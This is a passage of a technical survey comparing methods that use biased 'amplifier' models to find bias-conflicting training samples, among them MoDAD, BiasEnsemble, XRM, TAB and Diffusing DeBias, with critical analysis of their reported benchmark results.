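A simpler way to divide each class is to check whether a sample's features lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, prove that this separates the exceptions perfectly in a two-class model where the core feature has size 1, the spurious feature has size *B*, and a share ρ of the samples is aligned. The condition is

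$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1.$$

This is the condition that Fazla and Hashemi derived for the spurious feature to dominate early training, where the spurious feature has strength *B*² and the core feature has strength 1. With 95% aligned samples, *B* only has to reach 1.05. If the spurious feature is weaker, the exceptions stay on their own class's side and the method finds none of them.

### Treating exceptions as anomalies

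MoDAD (Model Debiasing with Anomaly Detection), the method of Pastore and colleagues, assumes that the aligned samples of a class lie close together in a biased model's features and that the few exceptions are scattered outside. It trains an amplifier with the GCE loss from Learning from Failure, which keeps the exceptions distinct from the rest. For each class, it then fits a one-class support vector machine to the features of the images that the amplifier classifies correctly. This algorithm draws a boundary around typical samples.

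MoDAD marks half as many samples as presumed exceptions as the amplifier misclassified. If the amplifier gets 6% of a class wrong, MoDAD marks the 3% with the most unusual features. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% exceptions, MoDAD reached 50.5% accuracy with this threshold and 37.9% with the algorithm's default, less than the 39.9% from ordinary training.

Pastore and colleagues measure how well MoDAD finds exceptions with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect selection. On Waterbirds, MoDAD scored 0.70, against 0.42 for JTT and 0.36 for GEORGE. Pooling both kinds of exception in the counts above gives about 0.48 for JTT, so MoDAD's lead may be somewhat smaller. On BFFHQ, where one training image in 200 is an exception, MoDAD scored 0.75.

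MoDAD debiases an ordinary biased model by fine-tuning it on batches that contain extra copies of the presumed exceptions, some of them altered. Pastore and colleagues ran this step with three different selections of images.

| Selection | BAR, all test images | Waterbirds, exceptions | BFFHQ, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT's error set | 63.3% | 87.9% | 61.1% |
| One detector for all classes | 61.2% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
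| One detector per class (MoDAD) | 69.8% | 89.4% | 68.3% |
| No debiasing | 58.0% | 84.3% | 60.1% |

Only the selection differs between the first three rows, so this is good evidence that a more accurate selection helps, at least on BAR and BFFHQ. On Waterbirds, the advantage over JTT's set is only 1.5 points. The Waterbirds figures pool both kinds of exception, so they aren't comparable with the worst-group accuracies that the paper lists beside them for other methods. The selection could also be improved, since on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions, the same fine-tuning reached 36.0% with the true exceptions and 27.3% with the ones MoDAD selected.

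Unusual features can have other causes, such as a wrong label. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) takes the opposite approach to MoDAD and removes outliers from JTT's error set, because the set may contain annotation errors, which upweighting would amplify. Distance from the other samples in a class can't by itself show whether a sample is mislabeled or an exception to the shortcut. MoDAD also needs the exceptions to be rare within each class. That condition would not hold for the symmetric shortcut in CelebA, "women are blond, men are not", because women make up 52% of the people who aren't blond. On the original CIFAR-10, which has no known bias, MoDAD lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 82.9%.

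All these methods except GEORGE's variant with BiT find exceptions using a model trained on the same images it has to sort. Such a model can fit the exceptions too, and then it no longer makes the mistakes that would reveal them. If MoDAD's amplifier has fitted every image in a class, for example, the method's threshold marks no exceptions in that class.

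## How bias-conflicting samples spoil the amplifier, and what prevents it

A bias amplifier trains on bias-conflicting samples as well as aligned ones, and this can cause two problems. The first is interference, where bias-conflicting samples weaken what the amplifier learns about the background. The amplifier should learn that a forest means "landbird", so a waterbird in a forest is effectively a mislabelled example and pushes the amplifier to use the bird instead. The second is memorisation, which happens later. Once the amplifier has fitted the bias-conflicting samples, their losses are as low as those of aligned samples, so its errors no longer identify them.

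Accuracy on new exceptions helps to show whether the amplifier has learned to recognise birds or has only memorised training examples, because it rises only in the first case. Fixing one fault can leave the other in place. For example, using predictions on held-out examples avoids the effect of memorisation, but it doesn't help if the amplifier has learned to recognise birds.

### Exceptions as noisy labels

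Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, tested how much the exceptions harm an amplifier. They trained two versions of Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, both with 1% exceptions. In one, the amplifier learned from the class labels with generalised cross-entropy, the loss that Nam and colleagues chose because it favours easy samples. In the other, it learned from true bias labels with ordinary cross-entropy, so if most zeros are red, a red 7 has the same label as a red 0.

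Compared with the amplifier given true bias labels, the one given class labels was more accurate on unbiased test images, which is a flaw in an amplifier. It also produced a smaller difference in weight between exceptions and aligned images, and its target model was less accurate on both datasets. So the exceptions do harm even under a loss designed to reduce their influence. The comparison doesn't fully separate interference from memorisation, because an amplifier with true bias labels also has no exceptions to memorise. The evidence for interference is the higher accuracy on test images, which the amplifier can't have memorised.

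In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues removed some of the amplifier's training images but left the target model's data unchanged. They used the true bias labels to choose which images to remove, and trained the amplifier with ordinary cross-entropy. The table shows the target model's accuracy on unbiased test images. Dogs & Cats contains pet photographs in which the animal's colour is the spurious attribute.

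| Aligned images kept | Exceptions kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing four fifths of the bias-conflicting images raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points. Also removing bias-aligned images cancelled much of the gain, because the amplifier needs them to learn the shortcut.

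Exceptions make up the same share of the amplifier's data in the last row as in the first, so interference should be about as strong. The target model is still 5 to 8 points more accurate in the last row, although its amplifier trained on only a fifth of the images. A likely reason is that the amplifier never saw four fifths of the exceptions and so couldn't memorise them. If so, part of the gain in the other rows also comes from preventing memorisation.

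### BiasEnsemble: filtering the amplifier's data

Without bias labels, one has to guess which images to remove. Lee and colleagues do this with a method they call BiasEnsemble.

1. Train a preliminary amplifier with generalised cross-entropy for 1,000 steps, a fiftieth of the length of the main training. Repeat this five times from different random starting weights.
2. For each training image, count how many of the five models give the correct label a probability of at least 99%.
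3. Keep the image if at least three of them do, and drop it otherwise.
4. Train the final amplifier on the remaining images with ordinary cross-entropy, alongside a target model that trains on all of them.

The final amplifier still computes a loss for the dropped images, because the target model's weights depend on it. These losses come from held-out predictions, so memorisation can't lower them.

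The method uses five models because a bias such as gender consists of several visible features, and a briefly trained network may pick up only some of them. Lee and colleagues checked this on BFFHQ with heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. These regions covered 98% of the lips and 4% of the hair in one model, and 18% of the lips and 37% of the hair in another.

The next table shows how many images the filter kept when exceptions made up 1% of the data, and the resulting accuracy on unbiased test images. For BAR, Lee and colleagues built a version with 14 exceptions.

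| Dataset | Aligned images kept | Exceptions kept | Learning from Failure | With BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.4% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| BFFHQ | 92.2% | 24.4% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Dogs & Cats | 88.6% | 9.5% | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| BAR | 98.4% | 51.4% | 70.2% | 73.4% |

On BFFHQ, the filter dropped about 145 of the 192 exceptions and about 1,480 aligned images, so only 9% of the dropped images were exceptions. The dropped images would make a poor error set for Just Train Twice, which upweights everything in that set. Losing the aligned images does little harm here because about 17,500 remain.

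A stricter filter, which kept only images on which all five models were confident, removed too many aligned images. On BFFHQ it kept just 2.3% of the exceptions, but it also kept only 57% of the aligned images, and accuracy fell to 70.0%. (The paper describes this rule the other way round, but only this reading fits its counts.) A filter with a single preliminary model was less reliable than one with five. On Dogs & Cats, its accuracy was 77.0%, with a standard deviation between runs of 6.6 points, compared with 1.1 for five models.

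Filtering the data matters more than the number of amplifiers. Lee and colleagues also trained five amplifiers on unfiltered data throughout training and averaged their predictions. Accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 66.7%, ten points below ordinary Learning from Failure, and on BFFHQ it hardly changed. All five amplifiers trained on the same bias-conflicting samples, and their accuracy on unbiased test images rose during training, so averaging couldn't remove what they had all learned from those samples.

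These are the best accuracies each run reached on the test images at any point in training. Someone without a labelled test set couldn't know when to stop, so the figures are probably too high for every method in the comparison. They may also hide harm from memorisation late in training.

BiasEnsemble reduces the interference from conflicting samples but doesn't eliminate it. At the end of training, the ordinary amplifier correctly classified 55.8% of the conflicting test images in BFFHQ, compared with 38.0% for the filtered one. On BAR the figures were 69.1% and 53.5%. A model that relied on gender alone would get every conflicting BFFHQ image wrong. Some of the filtered amplifier's remaining accuracy may come from conflicting samples that passed the filter. But age is also visible in the aligned faces, so an amplifier could learn something about it even from perfectly filtered data.

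The method prevents the amplifier from memorising a bias-conflicting sample only if it drops that sample. In BFFHQ, 47 remain, and the final amplifier can memorise them during its 50,000 training steps. In BAR, about half remain.

### A committee trained on small samples

*Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, by Kim, Hwang and colleagues, also combines several biased models, but trains each on a small random sample of the data. The models are small classifiers that share a fixed, self-supervised feature extractor. Self-supervised training doesn't use class labels, so the extractor is less likely to favour the spurious attribute. On CelebA the committee has 40 classifiers, each trained on 300 images.

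A sample of 300 CelebA images contains two or three blond men on average, so most committee members should learn the shortcut. The committee's predictions are also close to held-out predictions, because its members train on at most 12,000 of the 162,770 training images between them, and about 93% of the images are in no member's sample. Kim and colleagues chose small samples to make the members diverse and biased, but small samples also leave little opportunity for memorisation.

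If *c* of the *m* members classify an image correctly, the main classifier gives it the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{c/m + 0.02}.$$

An image that every committee member classifies correctly has a weight of 0.98. The weight is 1.9 if half of them are right and 50 if none are. An image therefore gets a very high weight only if almost all members misclassify it, which limits the influence of a single badly trained member.

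After a warm-up, the committee members also learn to reproduce the main classifier's predictions on images outside their own samples. As the main classifier learns the easier exceptions, the committee does too, and the weight shifts to the harder ones. This could reintroduce memorisation, because the main classifier trains on every image. If it memorised an image of a blond man, the committee would learn to classify that image correctly, and the image's weight would fall.

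Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method one after another on CelebA.

| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the self-supervised features | 38.5% |
| One biased classifier, with its errors weighted 50 times | 64.1% |
| Committee | 81.3% |
| Committee that also learns from the main classifier | 85.5% |

The last step helped overall, despite any memorisation it allowed. The gain from replacing one classifier with a committee is harder to interpret because the weighting rule also changed. But worst-group accuracy also rose with committee size up to about 40 members, which suggests that size itself matters.

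On other datasets the committee added little. It raised accuracy on the conflicting images of BAR from 60.9% to 62.0%, and on NICO, a set of animal photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds in the test data, from 52.2% to 52.8%. Ordinary training without the self-supervised features reached 35.3% on BAR, so most of the method's advantage on that dataset comes from better features. The extractor for BAR also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that results on CelebA vary noticeably between runs because the samples are random.

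### How memorisation erases the signal

Hu and colleagues observed memorisation directly. They trained amplifiers on CelebA to recognise smiles, with gender and age as spurious attributes, and measured the error rate on each group of training images after every epoch. The error rates on the exceptions kept falling under both ordinary and generalised cross-entropy, and were close to zero by the end with ordinary cross-entropy.

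The same kind of amplifier classified 68.5% of new exceptions correctly. The gap between almost 100% and 68.5% comes from memorisation. But 68.5% is still high for a model that is supposed to fail on exceptions, so the amplifier had also learned something about smiles. Using generalised cross-entropy barely changed the figure, which was 68.4%.

This loss delays memorisation but does not prevent it. As the amplifier becomes more confident in the shortcut, the aligned images' gradients shrink faster than those of the exceptions, so with enough training the exceptions regain much of the influence that the loss removed. In the earlier example, with ten digits and 99 aligned images for every exception, the exception's gradient was 0.9% as large as the aligned images' gradients combined when the amplifier was 99% confident. It is 3.4% as large at 99.99% confidence and 14% at 99.9999%.

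The obvious remedy is to stop training the amplifier early, but the right moment is hard to find. Liu and colleagues varied the training time of Just Train Twice's first model on Waterbirds between 20 and 100 epochs. The second model's worst-group accuracy was high when the first had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and lower when it had trained for less or more time. Stopping too early does harm because the first model hasn't fully learned the shortcut and also misclassifies aligned images. The best stopping time also differs greatly between datasets. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues trained the first model for a single epoch.

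In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) measured how stopping time affects earlier methods that use a first model's errors to find groups. On Waterbirds, these methods reached 79% worst-group accuracy when the first model's training stopped at the best moment and 68% when it didn't. Ordinary training reached 61%, so poor timing lost 11 of the 18 points that these methods could have gained. Finding the best moment requires validation images with group labels.

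### Echoes: lowering the weight of mistakes

Hu and colleagues' own method, Echoes, keeps the amplifier from later learning the images it gets wrong. Every training image starts with a weight of 1. After each epoch, the method halves the weights of the images the amplifier misclassified. It skips any class with an error rate above a set limit, because the amplifier hasn't yet learned the shortcut for that class. The target model uses the inverse weights, rescaled so that every class has the same total.

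An image that the amplifier misclassifies ten times ends up with a weight of 1/1,024 for the amplifier and, before rescaling, 1,024 for the target model. Memorising it would then barely reduce the amplifier's loss. But an image's weight for the amplifier never goes back up, so an aligned image that the amplifier misclassifies only in the first three epochs keeps a weight of 1/8 and counts eight times as much for the target model as an image that was never misclassified. An exception that the amplifier gets right from the start keeps its full weight for the amplifier and gets no extra weight for the target model.

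With this scheme, the amplifier's error rate on the training exceptions stayed high throughout, so the scheme addresses memorisation. But it hardly reduced interference. On CelebA, the amplifier still correctly classified 65.5% of new exceptions, only three points less than with ordinary training.

Echoes raised worst-group accuracy for smiles from 36.0% to 58.7%, while average accuracy over the groups fell from 76.0% to 69.5%. On BFFHQ with 0.5% exceptions, worst-group accuracy rose from 35.6% to 48.8%, and the average fell by about one point.

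### TAB: using the whole loss history

Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB), a method from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, lets the amplifier memorise bias-conflicting samples and uses each image's full history of training losses to identify them. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they found that the share of these samples identifiable from a single point in training fell quickly as training went on, and at a different rate on each dataset. The full loss history retains the information needed to identify them.

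1. Train a helper model in the ordinary way until its training accuracy stops improving, and record its loss on every training image after each epoch. With *T* epochs, each image has a history of *T* numbers.
2. Within each class, divide the histories into two clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups points around the nearest of *k* centres. Here *k* = 2.
3. Treat the smaller cluster as the presumed exceptions, and repeat randomly chosen images from it until it is as large as the other.
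4. Train a new model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose that an aligned image has losses of 0.69, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.00 over four epochs, and an exception has losses of 0.69, 3.00, 1.50 and 0.00. At the end nothing distinguishes them. As points in four dimensions, however, their histories lie

$$\sqrt{0^2 + 2.95^2 + 1.49^2 + 0^2} \approx 3.3$$

apart, and clustering can still separate them. The method also doesn't need a stopping time or an upweighting factor, so it adds no settings to tune.

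Worst-group accuracy rose in every test with known groups. The table compares TAB with ordinary training and Group DRO, which had the true group labels for training. Nobody used group labels to choose settings, which partly explains why the figures are lower than in other papers. Even-Odd is a two-class version of Colored MNIST, and the CelebA results come from training on 15% of the usual training set.

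| Dataset | Ordinary training | TAB | Group DRO | Exceptions TAB found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Odd, 1% exceptions | 56.0% | 81.9% | 57.7% | 66% |
| Colored MNIST, 2% exceptions | 47.0% | 63.3% | 59.3% | 29% |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 55.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| CelebA | 34.8% | 40.0% | 85.7% | 41% |

TAB closed 47% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO on Waterbirds but only 10% on CelebA, although it found the same share of the exceptions on both. The difference probably comes from what else the smaller clusters contained. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that exceptions make up 66% of the enlarged Waterbirds dataset and 9% of the enlarged CelebA dataset. The Waterbirds figure can't be right as described, because the smaller clusters make up exactly half of the enlarged data, so exceptions could be at most about 52% of it even if those clusters held nothing else. The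 figures make more sense as shares of the smaller clusters, which would mean that more than nine in ten of the repeated CelebA images were aligned.

TAB deals with memorisation, because fitting an exception at the end of training doesn't erase its earlier losses, but it does nothing about interference. An exception that the helper model gets right from early on may never have an unusual loss history, which may be one reason TAB missed 59% of the exceptions on Waterbirds. The clustering also always finds two groups, whether or not the data contain a shortcut. On CUB, a set of bird photographs without a known bias, TAB lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 73.0%, though accuracy on the worst class rose slightly.

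### XRM: held-out predictions and changed labels

Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, uses held-out predictions to counter memorisation and changes the labels of likely exceptions to counter interference.

XRM splits the training data at random into two halves and trains one network, called a twin, on each. Every training image is new to one twin, so that twin can't predict its label from memory.

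Holding images out isn't enough by itself. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ordinary training reaches about 62% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so a twin would classify many of the exceptions it has never seen correctly. XRM therefore changes labels during training. At each step, it takes the class that the held-out twin considers most likely for an image. If the twin gives that class a probability *p* and there are *n* classes, the image's label changes to that class with probability

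$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Suppose a waterbird on land is in the first twin's half, and the second twin assigns a 90% probability to landbird. With two classes, the probability of flipping the label is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the second twin assigned only 55%, the flip probability would be 0.1. An untrained network gives both classes about 50%, so hardly any labels change at the start, when mistakes are random.

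After the flip, the first twin trains on this image as a landbird. The image now supports the background rule instead of contradicting it, so the twin can fit it without memorising anything. The first twin then relies more on the background when it predicts the images in the second twin's half, which leads to more flips there. If all goes well, the labels end up describing the background instead of the bird, and the twins resemble the amplifier that Lee and colleagues trained on true bias labels, without needing such labels themselves.

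After training, XRM compares both twins' predictions with the original labels and marks an image as an exception if either twin is wrong. It can mark validation images the same way, although neither twin has trained on them. The marks split each class into two groups, which Group DRO or a similar method can use for training and for choosing settings.

XRM tries several combinations of settings for the twins and keeps the one with the most changed labels at the end of training. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels was closely related to the final classifier's worst-group accuracy. Almost all the changes were in the two small groups, and their number levelled off during training, so the method doesn't need an exact stopping time.

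The table shows the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO with different sources of groups.

| Dataset | Classes as groups | XRM groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Average | 67.7% | 80.4% | 80.5% |

With Group DRO, XRM's groups worked about as well as the true ones, but with simpler methods they did worse. When the researchers discarded examples until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with the true ones. On CivilComments, it was 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with the true ones. Good results with Group DRO therefore don't mean that XRM recovered the true groups.

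Pezeshki and colleagues also report that XRM averages 78.1% over seven datasets, compared with 70.1% for human labels. The whole advantage comes from a two-class Colored MNIST, where XRM's groups gave 69.7% and the human ones 10.1%. The human labels there record only which of two batches an image came from. Colour matched the class in 80% of one batch and 90% of the other, so the labels don't separate aligned images from exceptions, and Group DRO couldn't benefit from them. Without this dataset, XRM averages 79.5% and human labels 80.1%.

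A test on artificial images gives more direct evidence that the twins rely on the shortcut. Each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a piece of clothing in the bottom half. The clothing defined the class, and the digit matched it 99% of the time. When the researchers blanked out the digit, an XRM model's outputs became almost the same for every image, so it had been relying almost entirely on the digit. An ordinary model's outputs still varied somewhat with the clothing. Group DRO reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups and 85.3% with the true groups, compared with 50.7% for ordinary training.

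It is less clear how much each part of XRM contributes. Pezeshki and colleagues report that both the held-out predictions and the label changes are essential, but give no figures. In the experiments with photographs, the twins were single layers on top of a fixed, pretrained network, which also limits memorisation. On CelebA, such a layer would have to fit about 81,000 images with a few thousand weights, so it couldn't memorise most of the exceptions even without the other precautions.

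### What held-out mistakes can't distinguish

Held-out mistakes, like high losses, don't distinguish exceptions from mislabelled images. CrossSplit, an earlier method for training with wrong labels, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data, but it treats the same kind of confident mistake as a sign of a wrong label and corrects the label.

A more basic difficulty is that XRM assumes the easier attribute is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on four versions of a two-class Colored MNIST, two with the digit's shape as the core attribute and two with colour. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the core attribute.

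| Core attribute | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Ordinary training | XRM with Group DRO | Core attribute only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM came close to the best possible accuracy when shape was the core attribute. When colour was the core attribute, XRM did much worse than ordinary training, because the twins learned colour and Group DRO then trained the classifier not to use it.

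The first and last rows have statistically identical training data. In both, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. The rows differ only in which of these correlations still holds in the test data, so no method that uses only the training images and class labels can distinguish the two cases.

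## Training the amplifier on generated images

BiasEnsemble removes suspected exceptions from the amplifier's training data, and XRM changes their labels. Diffusing DeBias (DDB), which Ciranni and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, replaces all the training data with new images from a generator trained on the biased dataset. The amplifier is trained only on these generated images, so its predictions on the real ones should all be held-out predictions. If nearly all the generated images follow the shortcut, few exceptions remain to interfere with learning it.

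### From noise to a labelled image

The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, the method takes a real image $x_0$ and blends it with random Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps, so noise gradually replaces the image. The network receives the noisy image, the step *t* and the class label *y*, and learns to predict the added noise ε. Generating a new image starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and works backwards, subtracting a little of the predicted noise at each step. With the label "waterbird", the result should be a waterbird.

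Classifier-free guidance makes the label count for more. The training procedure occasionally withholds the label, for example one time in ten, so the network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. During generation, DDB combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

With *w* = 0, the network generates the image from the label with no further adjustment. A larger *w* pushes the image away from what is typical of the whole dataset and towards what distinguishes its class.

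### Why the images follow the shortcut

A generator that copied the Waterbirds training set perfectly would put 95% of its waterbirds on water. Guidance can raise this share further. By Bayes' rule, the combined prediction steers each noisy image in the direction of

$$\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) + w\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x),$$

so it favours images that are likely for the class and also make the class easy to guess. Suppose that an image is still so noisy that only the background is recognisable. In the training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. At *w* = 1, these probabilities multiply the original odds of 19 to 1 in favour of water by another 54, which gives about 99.9% waterbirds on water. The same calculation gives 99.2% landbirds on land. Once the bird itself is visible, the class is obvious on either background, and guidance no longer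 favours one over the other. The calculation is therefore an idealised upper estimate.

Ciranni and colleagues asked three annotators to check the generated images for the bias. The annotators judged 98.35% of the images to be aligned with it for Waterbirds, 99.20% for BAR and 99.70% for BFFHQ. On Waterbirds, exceptions fell from 5% of the training images to 1.65% of the generated ones. On BFFHQ, they fell only from 0.5% to 0.3%. Among 2,000 images, that would be 6 exceptions instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BAR has no bias labels, so nobody knows whether its 99.20% is an increase.

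### Two recipes

The amplifier is a DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained with ordinary cross-entropy on 1,000 generated images per class. It needs neither generalised cross-entropy nor a carefully chosen stopping time, because its training set contains no real exceptions to memorise. Ciranni and colleagues then use the trained amplifier in two ways.

Recipe I is a two-step method. The amplifier classifies every real training image, and the recipe marks an image as an exception if the amplifier gets it wrong and its loss is unusually high:

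$$\hat y_i \neq y_i \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{L}_i > \mu + \gamma\sigma.$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the amplifier's loss over the real training images, and γ is 3 in the main experiments. The marks divide each class into two groups, and Group DRO trains the target model on these groups.

The threshold limits how many images the recipe can mark. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + γ²) of the values can lie more than γ standard deviations above the mean, so γ = 3 marks at most a tenth of the data. That is enough for Waterbirds and BFFHQ, but if 20% of a dataset's images were exceptions, the recipe would miss at least half of them.

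Recipe II trains the target model as in Learning from Failure, weighting each image by its relative difficulty score, but computes the amplifier's loss with the finished DDB amplifier. That amplifier stays frozen, so it can't start fitting the exceptions while the target model trains. As in the original method, though, aligned images get less weight when the target model begins to misclassify them.

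### Results

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, average test accuracy on BAR and accuracy on the conflicting test images of BFFHQ. For the last column, the models were trained on ImageNet-9, a set of 57,200 photographs in broad categories with texture and shape biases, and tested on ImageNet-A, a collection of images that classifiers consistently get wrong. A dash means the paper lists no result.

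| Method | Waterbirds | BAR | BFFHQ | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 51.9% | 60.1% | 30.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% | – |
| Biased committee | – | 62.0% | – | 36.0% |
| DebiAN | – | 69.9% | 62.8% | – |
| DDB, Recipe I | 90.8% | 70.4% | 74.7% | 39.8% |
| Recipe I without the loss threshold | 90.3% | 70.6% | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| DDB, Recipe II | 91.6% | 72.8% | 70.9% | 37.5% |

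Recipe II's result on Waterbirds matches the 91.4% that Group DRO reaches with true group labels. On BAR, Recipe I's lead over DebiAN is well within the variation between runs.

Recipe I does best on the BFFHQ exceptions, partly at the expense of the aligned faces. Half of the test set is aligned, and Recipe I's average accuracy over the whole set was 81.3%, so it must have classified about 88% of the aligned faces correctly. Recipe II's average was 83.2%, which implies about 95% on the aligned faces.

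Recipe II differs from Learning from Failure mainly in its amplifier, and gains almost 14 points on Waterbirds and 10 on BAR. But this amplifier also has a different architecture and ImageNet pretraining, so the generated images may not account for the whole gain. A fairer comparison would train the same DenseNet on the real images. On the project's web page, Ciranni and colleagues state that synthetic images work significantly better than real ones, but give no figure.

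The paper also tests DDB on UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to distinguish urban cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object usually match the class. Both contradict the class in only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%). The paper reports how far accuracy on such images falls below overall accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data. Subtracting this gap from the overall accuracy gives the accuracy on such images.

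| Method | Overall | Gap in points | Accuracy when neither cue matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 63.2 | 34.0% |
| DDB, Recipe II | 98.6% | 46.7 | 51.9% |
| DDB, Recipe I | 86.4% | 0.1 | 86.3% |
| LLE | 96.7% | 5.9 | 90.8% |

Recipe I has the smallest gap, which Ciranni and colleagues present as an improvement over LLE, a method from the paper that introduced UrbanCars. But LLE is more accurate both overall and on the hardest images. Recipe I's gap is small partly because its accuracy on ordinary images is about ten points lower.

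### How well the amplifier sorts the real images

Ciranni and colleagues report a "bias-identification accuracy" of 89% on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ, where an image counts as an exception if the amplifier misclassifies it. If this accuracy is the share of all training images sorted correctly, both figures are lower than marking no images as exceptions would achieve, which is 95% on Waterbirds and 99.5% on BFFHQ.

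An accuracy of 96% on BFFHQ means about 770 images are sorted wrongly. The dataset has only 96 exceptions, so at least 670 of the errors must be aligned images marked as exceptions. True exceptions would make up at most 11% of the marked images, and by the same reasoning at most 31% on Waterbirds. If 96% is instead the average of the accuracies on aligned images and exceptions, these shares could be somewhat larger or smaller, depending on how the errors divide between the two groups.

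This would explain why the loss threshold helps on BFFHQ. Suppose the 96 exceptions have a loss of 5, 700 misclassified aligned images have a loss of 1, and all other images have a loss of 0.02. The threshold is then about 1.3, which removes the misclassified aligned images and keeps the exceptions. On Waterbirds, where exceptions are ten times as common, the threshold adds only half a point. Group DRO can also work with impure groups, as GEORGE and XRM showed.

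### Image count, guidance and cost

The paper is inconsistent about how many generated images the amplifier was trained on. According to the text, all main results use 1,000 images per class, but the ablation lists Recipe I's main Waterbirds result, 90.81%, at 2,000 images.

| Generated images | Recipe I | Recipe II |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.3% | 84.4% |
| 200 | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| 500 | 87.7% | 90.2% |
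| 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| 2,000 | 90.8% | 91.6% |

The appendix resolves this by describing 200 images as 100 per class and 2,000 as the total. Waterbirds has two classes, so the last row is the setting with 1,000 images per class. The first row therefore uses only 50 images per class, but worst-group accuracy is still more than 20 points higher than with ordinary training. Accuracy is still rising at 2,000 images, so more might help.

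Guidance matters less. Both recipes did best at *w* = 1.

| Guidance *w* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe I | 87.9% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 89.6% | 88.3% |
| Recipe II | 87.1% | 91.6% | 88.0% | 89.9% | 88.3% |

Without guidance, the generator is only meant to copy the training distribution, yet Recipe I already reaches 87.9%, so most of the benefit doesn't require the generator to exaggerate the bias. Someone without group labels couldn't tell that *w* = 1 was best and might lose up to about four points by choosing another value. The project's web page recommends a guidance scale of 7 to 15, which conflicts with these results.

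Unlike MoDAD, DDB doesn't seem to hurt accuracy when there is no shortcut. On the original CIFAR-10, Recipe I reached 84.2% and Recipe II 83.9%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training. Ciranni and colleagues suggest that the amplifier's errors direct the target model towards the most complex images, though gains of less than a point may also be due to chance.

The main drawback is the time it takes to train the generator. For BFFHQ, with 19,200 images, training took about 14 hours on one NVIDIA A30 graphics processor, even with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The generated images may also be worse if the training set is very small, which would limit the method's usefulness.

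### Does the design rule out memorisation?

According to the paper's poster, the amplifier "cannot memorize any bias-conflicting sample, by construction", because it is never trained on real images. This is true of direct memorisation, but Ciranni and colleagues train the generator on every real image, including the bias-conflicting ones. On Waterbirds, the generator trains for 150,000 steps with 32 images each, so it processes each of the 4,795 images about 1,000 times. If the generator memorised and reproduced an image of a waterbird in a forest, the amplifier could memorise the copy and later classify the original correctly.

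Based on the annotators' figures, copied training images could do only limited damage. If 1.65% of the 2,000 generated Waterbirds images are exceptions, the amplifier sees 33 of them. Even if each were an exact copy of a different training image, the amplifier could memorise only 33 of the 240 real exceptions, or 14%. On BFFHQ, the same calculation gives 6 of 96. Copies of aligned images would do no harm, since the amplifier is supposed to classify those correctly. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem when training on generated images, because so few of them are exceptions.

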